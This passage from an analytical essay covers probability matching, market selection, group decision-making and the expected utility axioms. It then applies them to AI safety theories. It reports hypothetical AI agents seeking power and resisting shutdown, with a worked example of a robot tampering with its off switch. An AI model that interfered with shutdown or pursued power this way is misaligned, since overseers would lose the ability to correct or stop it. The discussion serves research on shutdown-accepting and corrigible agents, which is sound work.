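g(f) = 0.8 ln(2f) + 0.2 ln(2(1 − f)) = ln 2 + 0.8 ln f + 0.2 ln(1 − f)

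The slope of this function is 0.8/f − 0.2/(1 − f). It falls as f rises and is zero only at f = 0.8, so the function has its unique maximum there. The same steps show that for any other reward frequency, the best share equals that frequency. Psychologists call this behaviour probability matching.

| Share taking the task action | Growth per generation, in nats (natural-log units) | Copies per original copy after 8 task and 2 conduct generations | How often the environment rewards a copy |
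|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 1 | 50% |
| 80% | 0.193 | 6.9 | 68% |
| 90% | 0.148 | 4.4 | 74% |
| 100% | minus infinity | 0 | 80% |

A lineage that always takes the task action dies out in the first conduct generation, which comes after five generations on average. Yet each of its copies has an 80% chance of a reward, compared with 68% (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2) for a copy in the matching lineage.

The copies have to randomise separately. If one random draw decided for all of them, the lineage would die out the first time the draw picked the wrong action for the environment. They also have to inherit the habit of randomising. If the offspring of a copy that took the task action always took it too, their lineage would eventually die out.

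### Why the maximisers disappear

Suppose a copy's utility is the number of its own offspring and its prior matches the true frequencies. The task action then has an expected utility of 1.6 and the conduct action 0.4, so the only maximiser is the policy that always takes the task action. That policy dies out with probability one, while the matching lineage keeps growing. The selection claim is therefore true for this utility function and prior. Ordinary reproduction removes the maximisers here, rather than a decree like the dress code in the earlier example of the walkers.

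The result doesn't depend on the exact utility function. A maximising copy that strictly prefers one action takes it every time, and Brennan and colleagues prove that a lineage dies out if it always takes one action in a situation where the environment sometimes rewards the other. This applies even to an agent that weighs task and conduct together and then takes whichever action scores higher.

The prior matters. A copy that thought the two states equally likely would be indifferent between the two actions, so every mixture of them maximises expected offspring under that prior. The complete class theorem predicts this, since no mixture dominates another. But a defender who relied on the theorem would have to attribute a false belief to every survivor.

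Expected numbers are misleading for the lineage as well. After ten generations, the always-task lineage has 1,024 copies per original copy with probability 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%, and otherwise has none. Its expected size is therefore about 110 copies per original, against 22 for the matching lineage. This average keeps growing while the chance that any copy is left shrinks towards zero, so maximising the expected size of the lineage leads to extinction just as surely as maximising one's own offspring.

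Kuhle (2015), in *Darwinian Adverse Selection*, obtains a similar result for agents that want only to survive and don't reproduce. He compares them to passengers choosing between a sound ferry and a leaking one. Rational passengers all board the sound ferry and drown together on the rare occasion when it sinks. Careless passengers split between the two ferries, so some always survive. Kuhle proves that survival maximisers die out with probability one, while some agents of every randomising type survive forever.

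That contrast depends on an infinite population. With 80/20 odds and 1,000 agents that match the frequencies, about 40% of those remaining drop out in a typical round, so none are left after roughly 14 rounds. They still outlast the maximisers, who are all gone after five rounds on average. The growing lineage is less vulnerable to this objection, because a large finite lineage that grows by 21% a generation will probably never die out.

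### Utility for the lineage, or a share for the copy

A defender of maximisation can reply that the winning policy does maximise expected utility, if the lineage is the agent and the logarithm of its size is the utility. The matching share is by definition the one that maximises expected log growth. There is also an independent reason to use the logarithm, which is that growth compounds over generations. But the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so the lineage's preferences about extinction violate continuity, like those of the agent that would accept no added risk of death.

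Another reply keeps the individual as the agent and changes what it values. Heller and Nehama (2021), in *Evolutionary Foundation for Heterogeneity in Risk Aversion*, list it among the standard results in the field. An individual's utility is now its share of the next generation, meaning its own offspring divided by everyone's. In a matching lineage of N copies, a successful copy supplies 1/(0.8N) of the next generation after a task state and 1/(0.2N) after a conduct state. Multiplied by the chances of success, these become

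0.8/(0.8N) = 0.2/(0.2N) = 1/N

so each copy is indifferent between the actions and maximises utility by taking either. If 90% of the copies took the task action, its expected share would fall to 0.89/N while the conduct action's rose to 2/N, and a copy would do better to switch to conduct.

The survivors maximise this utility function, so the selection claim is false if we use it. But the function doesn't explain which policy wins. Suppose a few always-task copies appear in a large matching population. Their share is multiplied by 1.25 with probability 0.8 and by zero with probability 0.2, so their expected share never changes. The function therefore ranks always-task, which eventually dies out, equal to matching, which outgrows it. Unlike a count of a copy's own offspring, the function also depends on what the other copies do.

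The lineage can also get its diversity from maximisers who hold different beliefs about which state is more likely. Kuhle suggests that some individuals may inherit the mistaken belief that the less likely state is the more likely one. If the two states have probabilities of 80% and 20%, the lineage would grow fastest with a fifth of every generation holding this belief.

Heller and Nehama get a similar effect from differences in taste. In their example, a safe option yields one offspring, and a risky option yields an average of either 4 or 0.25, the same for everyone who takes it. If everyone chooses the same option, the population doesn't grow in the long run, because 4 × 0.25 = 1. If half choose each, the population is multiplied by 2.5 in good generations and 0.625 in bad ones, so it typically grows by a factor of 1.25 per generation. A population of expected utility maximisers whose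 aversion to risk varies can split in this way if each generation has the same spread of tastes. In their simulations, a simple spread achieved 99.85% of the best possible growth rate. In the exactly optimal population, though, the preferences of agents between the two extremes of risk aversion can't be represented by expected utility.

*Agents which are EU-maximizing as a group are not EU-maximizing individually* shows how members of a maximising group can violate the axioms. In the post's example, two traders pool their money and want to maximise the expected logarithm of the total. Each applies the same rule to a trade without consulting the other, and their results are independent. Suppose a trade is equally likely to triple a trader's money or divide it by eight. If both make the trade, the expected logarithm changes by −0.022, so the rule should reject it. But if each tosses a coin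 to decide whether to trade, the change is +0.024. The rule ranks keeping the money above trading, but ranks a coin toss between the two above keeping the money. This violates independence, so the rule that each trader must follow to maximise the pair's expected utility has no utility function of its own.

### Separate risks and smaller losses

The advantage of mixing comes from the shared state. If each copy faced its own independent state, 80% of the copies that took the task action would succeed in every generation. The lineage would then grow each generation by a factor of 2[0.8f + 0.2(1 − f)], where f is the share of copies taking the task action. This factor is 1.36 at the matching share of 0.8 and 1.6 if every copy takes the task action. The policy that maximises each copy's expected offspring would therefore also be best for the lineage.

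Brennan and colleagues also calculate the best share for cases between fully shared and fully separate states. If all copies face the same state in half the generations and separate states in the rest, the best share is about 88%. If they face the same state in only a tenth of generations, it is about 97%. Copies share a risk when a platform judges them all by the same policy, and they face separate risks when each customer judges their own copy.

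The best share also depends on the penalty for a wrong choice. Suppose a copy that takes the task action in a conduct generation keeps a fraction η of its usual offspring, while a copy that fails at its task still leaves none. The best share is then 0.8/(1 − η), up to a limit of 1. Keeping a tenth raises it from 80% to 89%, and keeping a fifth raises it to 100%. The selection claim therefore holds only if a wrong choice is nearly fatal as well as shared, and if the environment rewards each action at least sometimes. In a sandbox, a test environment where a scorer checks only whether the task was done, the always-task lineage grows fastest.

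Robson (1996), in *A biological basis for expected and non-expected utility*, makes the same distinction in terms of the axioms. In a fixed environment, natural selection favours the type with the most expected offspring, and its choices among gambles satisfy expected utility theory. In a random environment, selection favours a type that is less averse to individual risk than to risk shared by the whole population, and its choices violate the theory. This type may even choose a gamble that has a lower chance of reaching any given level of outcome.

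For example, one gamble gives everyone 2 offspring or everyone 8, with equal chances. Over many generations, the type that takes it grows as if each individual had 4 offspring per generation, the square root of 2 × 8. In another gamble, each individual separately gets 2 or 7 with equal chances, which averages 4.5 over a large population. The type that takes the second gamble grows faster, although an individual who considered only her own chances would prefer the first. No utility function that increases with one's own offspring can therefore rank the second gamble higher.

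Okasha (2011), in *Optimal Choice in the Face of Risk*, argues that evolution fits theories that replace expected utility better than it fits expected utility itself, and names several authors who hold the opposite view. *On the biological foundation of risk preferences*, which models births and deaths in continuous time, partly supports expected utility. In that model, the best behaviour has a utility representation with separate terms for natural disasters and for variations in birth and death rates. The term for these variations is an ordinary von Neumann-Morgenstern utility.

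### A forager that seems to choose in a circle

Natural selection can also produce choices that look intransitive in an individual that maximises fitness perfectly. *Violations of transitivity under fitness maximization* (Houston, McNamara and Steer, 2007) shows this for an animal whose present options affect what it can expect later. An option it doesn't take now may insure it against a run of bad luck.

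An example with invented numbers reproduces the effect. An animal needs at least two units of food over two days, and the same feeding sites are available on both days.

- Site A gives one unit with probability 0.8, and otherwise nothing.
- Site B gives two units with probability 0.3, one unit with probability 0.4, and otherwise nothing.
- Site C gives two units with probability 0.48, and otherwise nothing.

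On the second day, the animal goes to whichever site gives it the better chance of making up what it still lacks.

| Sites available on both days | Better first choice | Other first choice |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | B: survives with probability 0.710 | A: 0.700 |
| B and C | C: 0.730 | B: 0.724 |
| A and C | A: 0.736 | C: 0.730 |

An observer who recorded only the first visits would conclude that the animal prefers B to A, C to B and A to C, which is a cycle. Starting at A is safer when the other option is C than when it is B, because an animal that finds nothing at A can still get both units from C the next day. If the other option is B, it has only a 0.3 chance of recovery.

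This animal maximises a utility function that assigns 1 to survival and 0 to starvation. Its preferences form a circle only if we treat the sites as the outcomes. The circle disappears if we include tomorrow's options in the description. An observer can justify including them without knowing what the animal will choose, because tomorrow's food affects its survival whatever it does today. A trader could not exploit the animal by offering it one site for another unless he also changed what would be available the next day.

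The University of Bristol's *Inconsistent preferences can be preferred by natural selection* describes a related case from later work by McNamara, Houston and Trimmer. In the university's example, a property developer renovates and sells one house at a time. House B may be the better purchase if only A and B are for sale, but A may be better if C is for sale too, because the houses take different lengths of time to renovate.

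### What markets select

Economists often apply the argument from competition to traders and firms, and expect those that remain in business to behave like maximisers. *Market Selection and Asset Pricing* (Blume and Easley, 2008) surveys when this is true.

In the main example, one of two states occurs each period, and traders buy securities that pay out in only one of them. Each trader's utility is the logarithm of what she consumes, and all are equally patient. A trader who thinks state A has probability 0.8 puts 80% of her investment into the security that pays in state A, whatever its price. She divides her dollars in proportion to the probabilities, as the matching lineage divides its copies. A trader who put every dollar on the likelier state would be ruined the first time the other state occurred.

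Suppose A has probability 0.8, as one trader believes, while a rival believes it is 0.9. Each time A occurs, the accurate trader's wealth relative to the rival's is multiplied by 0.8/0.9, and each time B occurs it is multiplied by 0.2/0.1. After eight As and two Bs, her wealth relative to his has grown by a factor of 1.56. The 80% lineage in the earlier table gains on the 90% lineage by the same factor. In the long run she owns nearly everything, and market prices approach the true probabilities. If nobody's beliefs are correct, the trader whose beliefs are closest to the truth comes to own nearly everything, and prices settle at her mistaken estimate.

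The result extends to other utility functions if traders can insure against every state and total resources stay within fixed bounds. Attitudes to risk then don't affect survival. A trader vanishes if someone else has a higher survival index, which is the logarithm of her discount factor minus the distance of her beliefs from the truth. This distance is relative entropy, which also measures how much growth a lineage loses by not matching. Patience can therefore outweigh accuracy. If the true probability is 0.8, a trader who believes 0.8 and has a discount factor of 0.95 has an index of −0.051. A trader who believes 0.7 and has a discount factor of 0.98 has an index of −0.046, so the accurate trader vanishes.

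Selection can fail if total resources grow or shrink too fast. It can also appear to fail in models that fix prices from outside. In one such model, overconfident traders come to dominate. Blume and Easley object that the traders in this model don't trade with one another, so nobody can profit from the overconfident traders' mistakes.

This work does not test whether expected utility maximisers beat other agents, because every trader in its main results is one. The market selects among the traders' beliefs and degrees of patience. Assuming that the traders are maximisers also restricts their forecasts very little, since Blume and Easley prove that any rule for predicting the next state from past ones is a rule that a Bayesian with some prior would use.

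The evidence on firms is more direct but mixed. In an earlier model by Blume and Easley, firms grow by reinvesting their earnings, and only profit maximisers remain. But they also report a 1999 model by Dutta and Radner in which firms that maximise expected discounted dividends almost surely fail in finite time, while firms that follow other rules may survive indefinitely and attract new investment. After a long time, almost none of the surviving firms are profit maximisers. This is close to a selection claim about firms, with discounted dividends as the utility. As with the lineage, the rules that survive could still maximise something else, such as the chance of staying in business.

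### Three voters and a circle

Combining the choices of individuals who are each consistent can also produce cycles. Experimenters who work with groups of animals have to rule this out. *Irrational behavior in C. elegans arises from asymmetric modulatory effects* reports that roundworms offered three odours in pairs preferred the first to the second, the second to the third, and the third to the first. The study found that disagreement among individual worms did not explain the cycle.

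With people, disagreement is often enough. Suppose three friends choose a holiday by majority vote:

| | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | sea | mountains | city |
| Ben | mountains | city | sea |
| Chloe | city | sea | mountains |

Three friends vote on destinations, two at a time. Anna and Chloe prefer the sea to the mountains, Anna and Ben prefer the mountains to the city, and Ben and Chloe prefer the city to the sea, so each of these preferences wins by two votes to one. Each friend has a transitive ranking and could have a utility function, but no utility function over the three destinations fits the group's votes.

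The group is therefore vulnerable to a money pump. A travel agent who charges a small fee for each change can move their booking from the sea to the city, then to the mountains, and then back to the sea. Each friend will have voted for two of the three changes.

If the friends foresaw the whole series, they would reject it unanimously, because all three prefer the sea without the fees. They could avoid this loss and still have no group ranking of the destinations. Committees that act only by unanimous consent also avoid it, but they leave some pairs unranked. The voters show that a group can be inconsistent even when its members are consistent, and that its behaviour depends on its decision procedure.

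### Groups without a representative agent

Economists often model a whole economy as if one person, a representative agent, made its choices. In *The Non-Existence of Representative Agents*, Jackson and Yariv (2018) ask when such an agent could exist. They assume everyone's utility belongs to one family, V(x, a), where x is what a person receives and a describes her tastes, such as her patience or dislike of risk. They require the representative agent's utility to belong to the same family. When people receive separate amounts, the agent's utility from the average amount must also equal the weighted average of everyone's utilities, however the amounts are divided.

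They prove that this is possible only if V has the form c·x + h(a). Utility must rise linearly with the amount received, at the same rate for everyone, so people can't differ in how much they dislike risk or value an extra unit. This is because a small increase in one person's amount changes the average by a fixed proportion of that increase, so it must also change total utility by a fixed proportion of the increase, whoever receives it and however much they already have.

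If two people's utility is the square root of what they receive, dividing 100 units equally gives an average utility of 7.1, while giving everything to one of them gives 5. The average amount is 50 either way, so no function of the average amount can represent the pair. But the average of their utilities is a utility function that depends on how much each person receives.

The same is true when people share a single reward. Jackson and Yariv consider people whose relative risk aversion, a measure of how strongly they dislike gambles in proportion to what they have, is the same at every level of reward. If two such people have risk aversions of 0.2 and 0.8, the average of their utilities has a risk aversion of 0.5 at a reward of 1 and about 0.24 at a reward of 100. The average therefore lacks the constant risk aversion that each person has, but it is still an ordinary utility function that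 the pair could maximise. The theorem is a serious problem for economists who give a whole economy the tastes of a typical person, but it doesn't show that the economy has no utility function.

The results on demand that Jackson and Yariv cite count more strongly against the idea of a market as an agent. Sonnenschein, Mantel and Debreu showed in the 1970s that total demand can violate the weak axiom of revealed preference even when each person's demand satisfies it. Roughly, a buyer satisfies the axiom if, after choosing one bundle when she could afford another, she never chooses the other when she could afford the first. A market that violates it does not behave like one shopper with a fixed utility function over total purchases. A defender could again define the market's utility over who gets what, but an observer who sees only total purchases could not check that claim.

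### Harsanyi's theorem

John Harsanyi proved in 1955 that if a group maximises expected utility and respects its members' unanimous views, its utility function is a weighted sum of theirs, plus a constant. The proof assumes that the group and each member have preferences over lotteries that satisfy the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms, and that the group is indifferent between two lotteries whenever every member is. If the group also prefers one lottery to another whenever every member does, the weights can all be zero or above, and at least one must be positive.

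The proof starts by listing each lottery's expected utility for every member. If two lotteries have the same list, every member is indifferent between them, so the group must be too. The group's utility therefore depends only on the list. When we mix two lotteries, each member's expected utility is the average of its values for the two lotteries, weighted by their probabilities in the mixture, and the same holds for the group's. A function that preserves weighted averages like this is a weighted sum plus a constant, so the group's utility is a weighted sum of the members' utilities plus a constant.

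Conversely, any group that agrees on weights for its members' utilities and maximises the weighted sum has a utility function. If each of the three friends assigns 2, 1 and 0 to their best, middle and worst holiday, each destination scores 3 in total, so a group that weights the friends equally is indifferent. If Anna's utility for the sea rises to 3, the group chooses the sea. Majority voting would still produce a cycle, because it ignores how strongly people feel.

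The theorem assumes that the group satisfies the axioms, so it doesn't prove that groups are maximisers. The voters, as a group, don't satisfy them, because their majority preferences are intransitive. A group may also have a reason to violate the axioms. Consider a parent with one treat and two equally deserving children. She may think that tossing a coin for it is fairer than giving it to either child, even though she doesn't mind which child gets it. Independence would require her to be indifferent between all three options. *Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV*, an online essay on combining people's values, would have her give up such intuitions, arguing that the axioms are far more basic than the feeling that a group's utility should include a term for equality. The parent could reply that the toss is part of the outcome, which again saves the theory by enlarging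 the domain.

Amartya Sen objected that Harsanyi had proved only that a weighted sum can represent the group's preferences, and that this has little ethical importance. In *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem*, Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015) reply by starting with a utilitarian ranking of riskless options that doesn't come from the theorem. They show that an observer who satisfies Harsanyi's conditions must evaluate options by a weighted sum of the utilities in that ranking. A representation is still enough to answer the narrower question of whether the group behaves like a maximiser.

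Differences in belief are harder to accommodate. Suppose two friends bet $10 on a match, each is 90% sure of winning, and each has to pay a $1 fee. Both expect to gain $7, so both agree to bet. But together they lose $2 whoever wins, so a group that maximises the equally weighted sum of their money must reject the bet. Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004), in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, conclude that a group need not endorse a unanimous choice that rests on contradictory beliefs. Under a suitably weaker unanimity condition, the group's utilities and probabilities are both weighted combinations of its members'. The group can then be a maximiser, but only if it sometimes rejects a choice that all its members favour.

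### Finding the agent

In each of these cases, some unit can be described as a maximiser, and the dispute is over whether that unit is the agent. The log-utility trader bets 20% of her dollars on the less likely state. Nobody thinks the separate dollars are agents, because she chose the division and bears the gains and losses. The lineage divides its copies in the same proportions, but in the basic model each copy inherits this division and nothing chooses it.

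One way to test a proposed agent is to change the odds. If the environment begins to reward the task in only 60% of generations, a maximiser of log growth that noticed the change would move to a 60% share. A lineage with an inherited share of 80% would stay at 80% and shrink by 0.085 nats a generation, whereas a 60% share would let it grow by 0.020. Expected log growth explains why this lineage won in its old environment but doesn't predict what the lineage does in a new one.

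A population of many such lineages does respond. Brennan and colleagues show that growth changes the proportions of the lineages as Bayes's rule changes the weights on competing hypotheses. If the shares initially range evenly from 0 to 1, then after n generations, k of which rewarded the task, the population's average share is (k + 1)/(n + 2). After any sequence of rewards, the population's total log growth is at most ln(n + 1) below that of the best fixed share, or less than 0.007 nats a generation over 1,000 generations. The response can be slow, though, because the average share still reflects a long history at the old odds.

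A single lineage whose copies keep count of past rewards and adjust their own choices follows the same formula, so we can't tell from the average share alone where the adjustment happens. We can find out by moving one copy to a new environment. If it and its descendants gradually change their share to suit the new odds, the copy itself can adapt. If they keep the old share until they die out, only the population could adapt, and neither the copy nor its lineage was maximising log growth in any sense that would predict its behaviour in the new environment.

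## What the constructions mean for theories that assume utility maximisers

Researchers who worry about advanced AI want to predict how an agent will behave in situations nobody has observed yet, and many of their theories assume that the agent maximises expected utility. How far the constructions threaten a theory depends on what it assumes. For example, one theory requires an exact maximiser, while another works only if the agent is not a maximiser at all.

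### Power as a means to any end

People have long worried that advanced AI will seek power whatever its goals are, because power helps with nearly all of them. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney 2025) makes this claim precise. In its model, an agent faces a finite decision tree with finitely many possible outcomes. The agent has a utility function over those outcomes and follows the strategy with the highest expected utility. An observer who knows nothing about the agent's goals treats the utility function as random, with no bias towards any outcome.

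An agent's power depends on which lotteries over outcomes it can bring about. On the simplest definition, one position gives more power than another if it offers all the same lotteries and at least one more. Tarsney proves that an agent with random goals is more likely than not to choose the more powerful position. Suppose that going left lets an agent pick any of three outcomes, while going right lets it pick only the first or the second. If there are no ties, the third outcome is best with probability 1/3, in which case the agent must go left. Otherwise the two directions are equally good and it tosses a coin, so overall it goes left with probability 2/3.

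The agent is certain to choose more power if the stronger position expands its options in every direction, so that every lottery in the smaller set lies strictly inside the larger one. Whatever it wants, it can then shift a little probability from a worse outcome to a better one. It will even accept a small enough risk of a bad outcome to reach such a position. Tarsney suggests that money, energy and computing power may come close to expanding an agent's options in this way. Staying alive usually does too, because a destroyed agent has only one lottery left, and it could normally have had that lottery by surviving and doing nothing.

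Most real choices open some options and close others. Tarsney proves that no measure of power can rank every pair of positions and still predict what an agent with random goals is likely to choose. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes. In one position, the agent can eliminate any one outcome and get each of the others with probability 1/9. In another, it can raise the chance of any one outcome to 1/4, leaving the rest at 1/12 each. The first position is better for an agent that hates one outcome and likes the others equally, while the second is better for an agent that wants only one outcome, since 1/4 is more than 1/9. An observer who doesn't know which sort of goal is more common can't predict which position the agent will choose.

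Tarsney expects the results to be most useful for predicting the behaviour of agents that have a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, the ability to bring about nearly any outcome with near certainty. Most maximisers will be tempted to seek such power unless they already expect something very good or would give up a lot by trying.

### Where the power results need a maximiser

Tarsney calls expected utility maximisation a substantive assumption and doubts that exploitability arguments justify it. The model's tree and set of outcomes are finite, so a best strategy always exists and every expectation is defined. In an infinite game, the agent may have to settle for a near-optimal policy. If utilities run from 0 to 1 and the agent accepts a shortfall of up to 0.01, it may pass up extra power worth less than 0.01 to it, but not power worth 0.5.

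The results partly extend to agents with incomplete preferences. Such an agent can be modelled as a committee of utility maximisers that plans ahead and rejects any plan if every member prefers another. If a stronger position expands the committee's options in every direction, any lottery it could choose in the weaker position lies strictly inside the stronger position's set, so the stronger position lets it adjust that lottery slightly in any direction. Unless some weighted average of the members' utilities is the same for all outcomes, one of these adjustments benefits every member, and the committee will choose the stronger position. For example, if two members want exactly opposite things, any change that helps one hurts the other, and the committee may stay in the weaker position.

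Changing the domain of utility weakens the theory more. Suppose that outcomes include how the agent got there, such as whether it broke a promise on the way. Then no outcome can follow from both going left and going right, so neither position's set of lotteries can include the other's. In the earlier example there are now five histories, three on the left and two on the right. Each is equally likely to be the best, so the agent goes left with probability 3/5 instead of 2/3. Tarsney's looser definition of power covers this case because it lets us relabel the outcomes before comparing the sets of lotteries. But it only guarantees that a random agent is at least as likely to choose the more powerful position as the other.

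Tarsney mentions agents that dislike seeking power for its own sake, and suggests that an agent we know nothing about is no more likely to have this aversion than the opposite attraction. That is reasonable if the agent's goals are random, but engineers don't choose goals at random.

Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, makes this objection to earlier theorems of the same kind. A theorem that assumes almost nothing about designers shows what might happen if they used no judgement, so at most it shows that they ought to use some. Thorstad also separates three claims: that power would help agents achieve their goals, that agents will pursue it, and that they will pursue it far enough to disempower humanity permanently. He writes that money would help him with many of his goals, but that he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values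 fairness, the rule of law and other people's welfare.

His restraint is compatible with maximising utility, as long as the robbery counts as part of the outcome. The example therefore challenges the assumption about what the goals are more than the assumption that agents maximise utility. Thorstad adds that existing AI systems can reproduce many human moral judgements, so anyone who expects superhuman systems to ignore morality has to argue for that view.

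He also objects that the earlier theorems describe agents clever enough to overpower humanity but model them as simple reinforcement learners. This objection has less force against Tarsney, whose agents may have any utility function over final outcomes. The two disagree less than they first seem to, since Tarsney does not claim that the goals of real AI systems will be anything like random.

### Whether exploitation turns AI into a maximiser

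The forecast that advanced AI will behave like a maximiser rests on the money-pump arguments. Bales divides the case for this forecast into three premises and rejects all of them: that anyone who violates one of the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms is exploitable, that advanced AI will not be exploitable, and that knowing it maximises expected utility would help us predict what it does.

Nobody has found a money pump for the continuity axiom. The closest thing is an agent that accepts no risk of death and therefore pays a penny to remove the risk, whether it is 10%, 1% or 0.01%. The agent gets something it wants each time, so it suffers no guaranteed loss, though its choices may look foolish. Bales imagines an AI that is designed to promote wellbeing and counts suffering in proportion to the number of people who suffer. It may treat infinitely many people suffering as infinitely bad, and pay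 to avoid any chance of it. Even if it considers only finite populations, its utility function is unbounded, so its expected utilities may be undefined, as in de Blanc's theorem. A well-meaning designer could therefore build an agent that has no policy with the highest expected utility.

Bales also argues that the benefits of being unexploitable are small. To run a money pump, a trader has to know the agent's preferences and control the goods it wants. Even a perfect maximiser can lose money to someone with better information about the stock market. Company boards still decide by majority vote despite fierce competition, although voting this way can produce cycles like the one in the three friends' holiday plans.

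Making the preferences consistent also has drawbacks. Computing exact expected utilities is intractable in a detailed model of the world, and engineers could put the same effort into making the system better at something else. An AI that designs its own successor may even have a reason to leave a cycle in place. Suppose it prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. To make the successor consistent, it has to change one of these preferences, perhaps by making the successor prefer A to C. The successor will then pay to get A instead of C, even though its designer prefers C. This is a problem for Omohundro's view that self-improvement leads almost any system towards maximisation.

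Bales makes the weaker forecast that exploitability will push AI towards approximating a maximiser, especially in situations that it often encounters and where others could take advantage of it. This forecast is informative only if we also know something about the system's goals, which we might learn by studying how current training methods shape them.

The weaker forecast is compatible with most of the constructions, because a tendency allows exceptions and an approximation allows near-optimal policies. Incomplete preferences remain in dispute. Bales suspects, contrary to Thornley, that a money pump against them works as a prediction of behaviour, but leaves the question open. The 80/20 population is a more serious problem, because selection there pushes individuals away from maximising their own expected offspring. Even a lineage that nearly maximises, with 99% of copies taking the task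 action, shrinks by about 21% a generation, while the lineage that matches the odds grows by about as much. Whether the forecast fails for real AI systems therefore depends partly on whether their copies share risks that are nearly fatal.

### Recovering a world-model from behaviour

Some theorems about agents require an agent to perform well but not to maximise utility exactly. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves that an observer can work out how the world operates by watching an agent that copes well with changes to it.

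Levine explains the method with an agent that chooses between two medical treatments. To add some numbers, suppose treatment B cures half of all patients, while treatment A cures only some of the patients who have a certain gene and nobody else. An experimenter varies the share of patients with the gene and tells the agent the current share. If the agent switches from B to A when the share passes 62.5%, it is acting as if A cures 80% of patients with the gene, because A would then cure 0.625 × 0.8 = 0.5 of all patients, the same as B.

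An observer can learn nearly as much from a merely competent agent as from a utility maximiser. Suppose A cures 80% of these patients, and the agent's choices never lower the overall cure rate by more than two percentage points. The agent must then switch when the share is between 60% and 65%, so the observer will estimate that A's cure rate is between 77% and 83%.

Richens and Everitt apply this to many changes in the environment and recover an approximate causal model of everything that affects the agent's utility. The model's error depends on the agent's regret, which is how far its expected utility falls short of the best policy's, and grows in proportion to regret when regret is small. The theorem holds for almost all decision problems in which the observer knows the utility function, each variable has finitely many values, and the agent's decision doesn't affect the environment that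 determines its utility.

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, cover agents whose actions do change the environment. The observer gives the agent goals that consist of up to n steps, such as reaching one state and then another. For every such goal, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance, where δ is its failure rate. The observer then sets goals that the agent can achieve in either of two incompatible ways. Its choice is evidence of which way is more likely to succeed. If P is the true probability that an action leads from one state to another, the observer's estimate is wrong by at most

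√[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

For a transition that happens half the time, the probability estimated from an agent with a 10% failure rate is off by at most 0.075 for goals of up to 101 steps, and by at most 0.024 for goals of up to 1,001 steps. With 1,001 steps, the error stays below 0.071 even if the agent achieves only a tenth of the best possible success rate. An agent that is competent only at goals it must reach on the next step provides no useful information about these probabilities.

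Richens and colleagues emphasise that they assume competence but none of the axioms of rationality. An agent that cannot rank the egg against the album can still fetch whichever one it is told to fetch. Richens and Everitt, by contrast, need a utility function because they measure regret in utility.

Both theorems assume a finite world and compare the agent with a best policy, so neither applies directly to Valdes's hidden-number game. But we can still measure a policy's regret as its shortfall from the least upper bound, even if no policy reaches that bound. Suppose losing the game subtracts 1 from a player's utility, and she always comes within 0.001 of the bound. If she names 19, she must assign a probability of at most 0.0005 to 19 being the hidden number. An observer who could vary the odds would probably learn much more, though showing this would require extending the proofs to infinitely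 many states. The approach fails if expected utility is undefined, because regret is then undefined too.

Each copy in the 80/20 population has a 68% chance of a reward when it could have had 80%, so its regret is considerable. Yet the copies reveal more about the environment than a maximiser would. Anyone who knows that they match the odds can infer the 80% from their choices. A maximiser would always take the task action, which shows only that the environment rewards the task at least half the time. The theorem by Richens and colleagues doesn't cover this case because it assumes an agent that doesn't randomise.

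The agent's behaviour implies the recovered model but, as Levine points out about the causal theorem, this doesn't mean that the agent represents the model internally in any particular form.

### Agents that accept shutdown

An agent that maximises utility often has a reason to resist shutdown, since it can achieve more if it keeps running. Thornley proposes to avoid this by giving AI agents incomplete preferences. His agent has ordinary preferences between histories with the same shutdown time, but it has a preferential gap between histories with different shutdown times, like the gap between the egg and the album.

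Suppose a robot will have built five machines by noon and ten by evening. There is a 0.5 chance that someone will switch it off at noon. Otherwise it runs until evening. The robot can reduce the chance of a noon shutdown to 0.1 by interfering with the switch, but it will then build one fewer machine.

| | Chance of noon shutdown | Machines if it stops at noon | Machines if it stops in the evening | Average |
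|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the switch alone | 0.5 | 5 | 10 | 7.5 |
| Interfere | 0.1 | 4 | 9 | 8.5 |

A robot that maximises the expected number of machines interferes with the switch. Thornley's robot leaves the switch alone, because interfering would leave it with one machine fewer at any given shutdown time, and it doesn't regard a later shutdown as compensation.

A designer could try to get the same result from a maximiser by adding a bonus to its utility for stopping at noon. If the bonus is worth exactly five machines, the robot is indifferent about when it stops. But if its evening output then rises to eleven, it will give up as much as 0.4 of a machine to cut the chance of a noon shutdown from 0.5 to 0.1. If the evening output stays at ten but the bonus is worth more than five machines, the robot has a reason to switch itself off early. A small change in either the bonus or the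 output ends the indifference, so Thornley's proposal needs a preferential gap instead.

The proposal fails if the gap closes, and Wentworth and Lorell's contracts show how that could happen even in an agent that follows Thornley's rule. Suppose a fair coin will decide which of two situations the robot faces. On heads, it is due to stop at noon with five machines, but it can prevent this and stop in the evening with ten. On tails, it is due to stop in the evening with ten machines, but it can arrange to stop at noon with six. If it never interferes, it has an even chance of stopping at noon with five machines or in the evening with ten. If it always interferes, the chance of each shutdown time is the same, but it has six machines at noon rather than five. A robot that chooses its whole plan before the toss will therefore prefer to interfere, which on heads means preventing its own shutdown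 at noon.

A robot that first considers the matter after the coin lands has no such reason. So the proposal is safer for agents that don't make binding plans across situations with different shutdown times, or that never face both kinds of opportunity. This restriction is awkward because Thornley relies on foresight to protect agents with incomplete preferences from losses.

The gaps also have to last through training and use. The agent may have no preference about keeping them, so designers would have to train them in and check that they remain.

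### Active inference

Active inference is a theory of agency from neuroscience in which an agent predicts its observations and acts to make those predictions come true. Instead of a utility function, the agent has a goal distribution g, which assigns high probability to the observations it wants. Levine gives the example of a creature whose goal distribution is concentrated on a body temperature of 37°C. Cold is surprising relative to that goal, so the creature puts on a coat.

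The agent scores each policy by its expected free energy and prefers a low score:

expected free energy = Σ E[−log g(xₜ)] − Σ I(zₜ; xₜ)

Here xₜ is the observation at step t and zₜ is the hidden state. The first sum measures how surprising the agent expects its observations to be, relative to its goals. I(zₜ; xₜ) is the mutual information between state and observation, or how much the agent expects to learn about the state from the observation.

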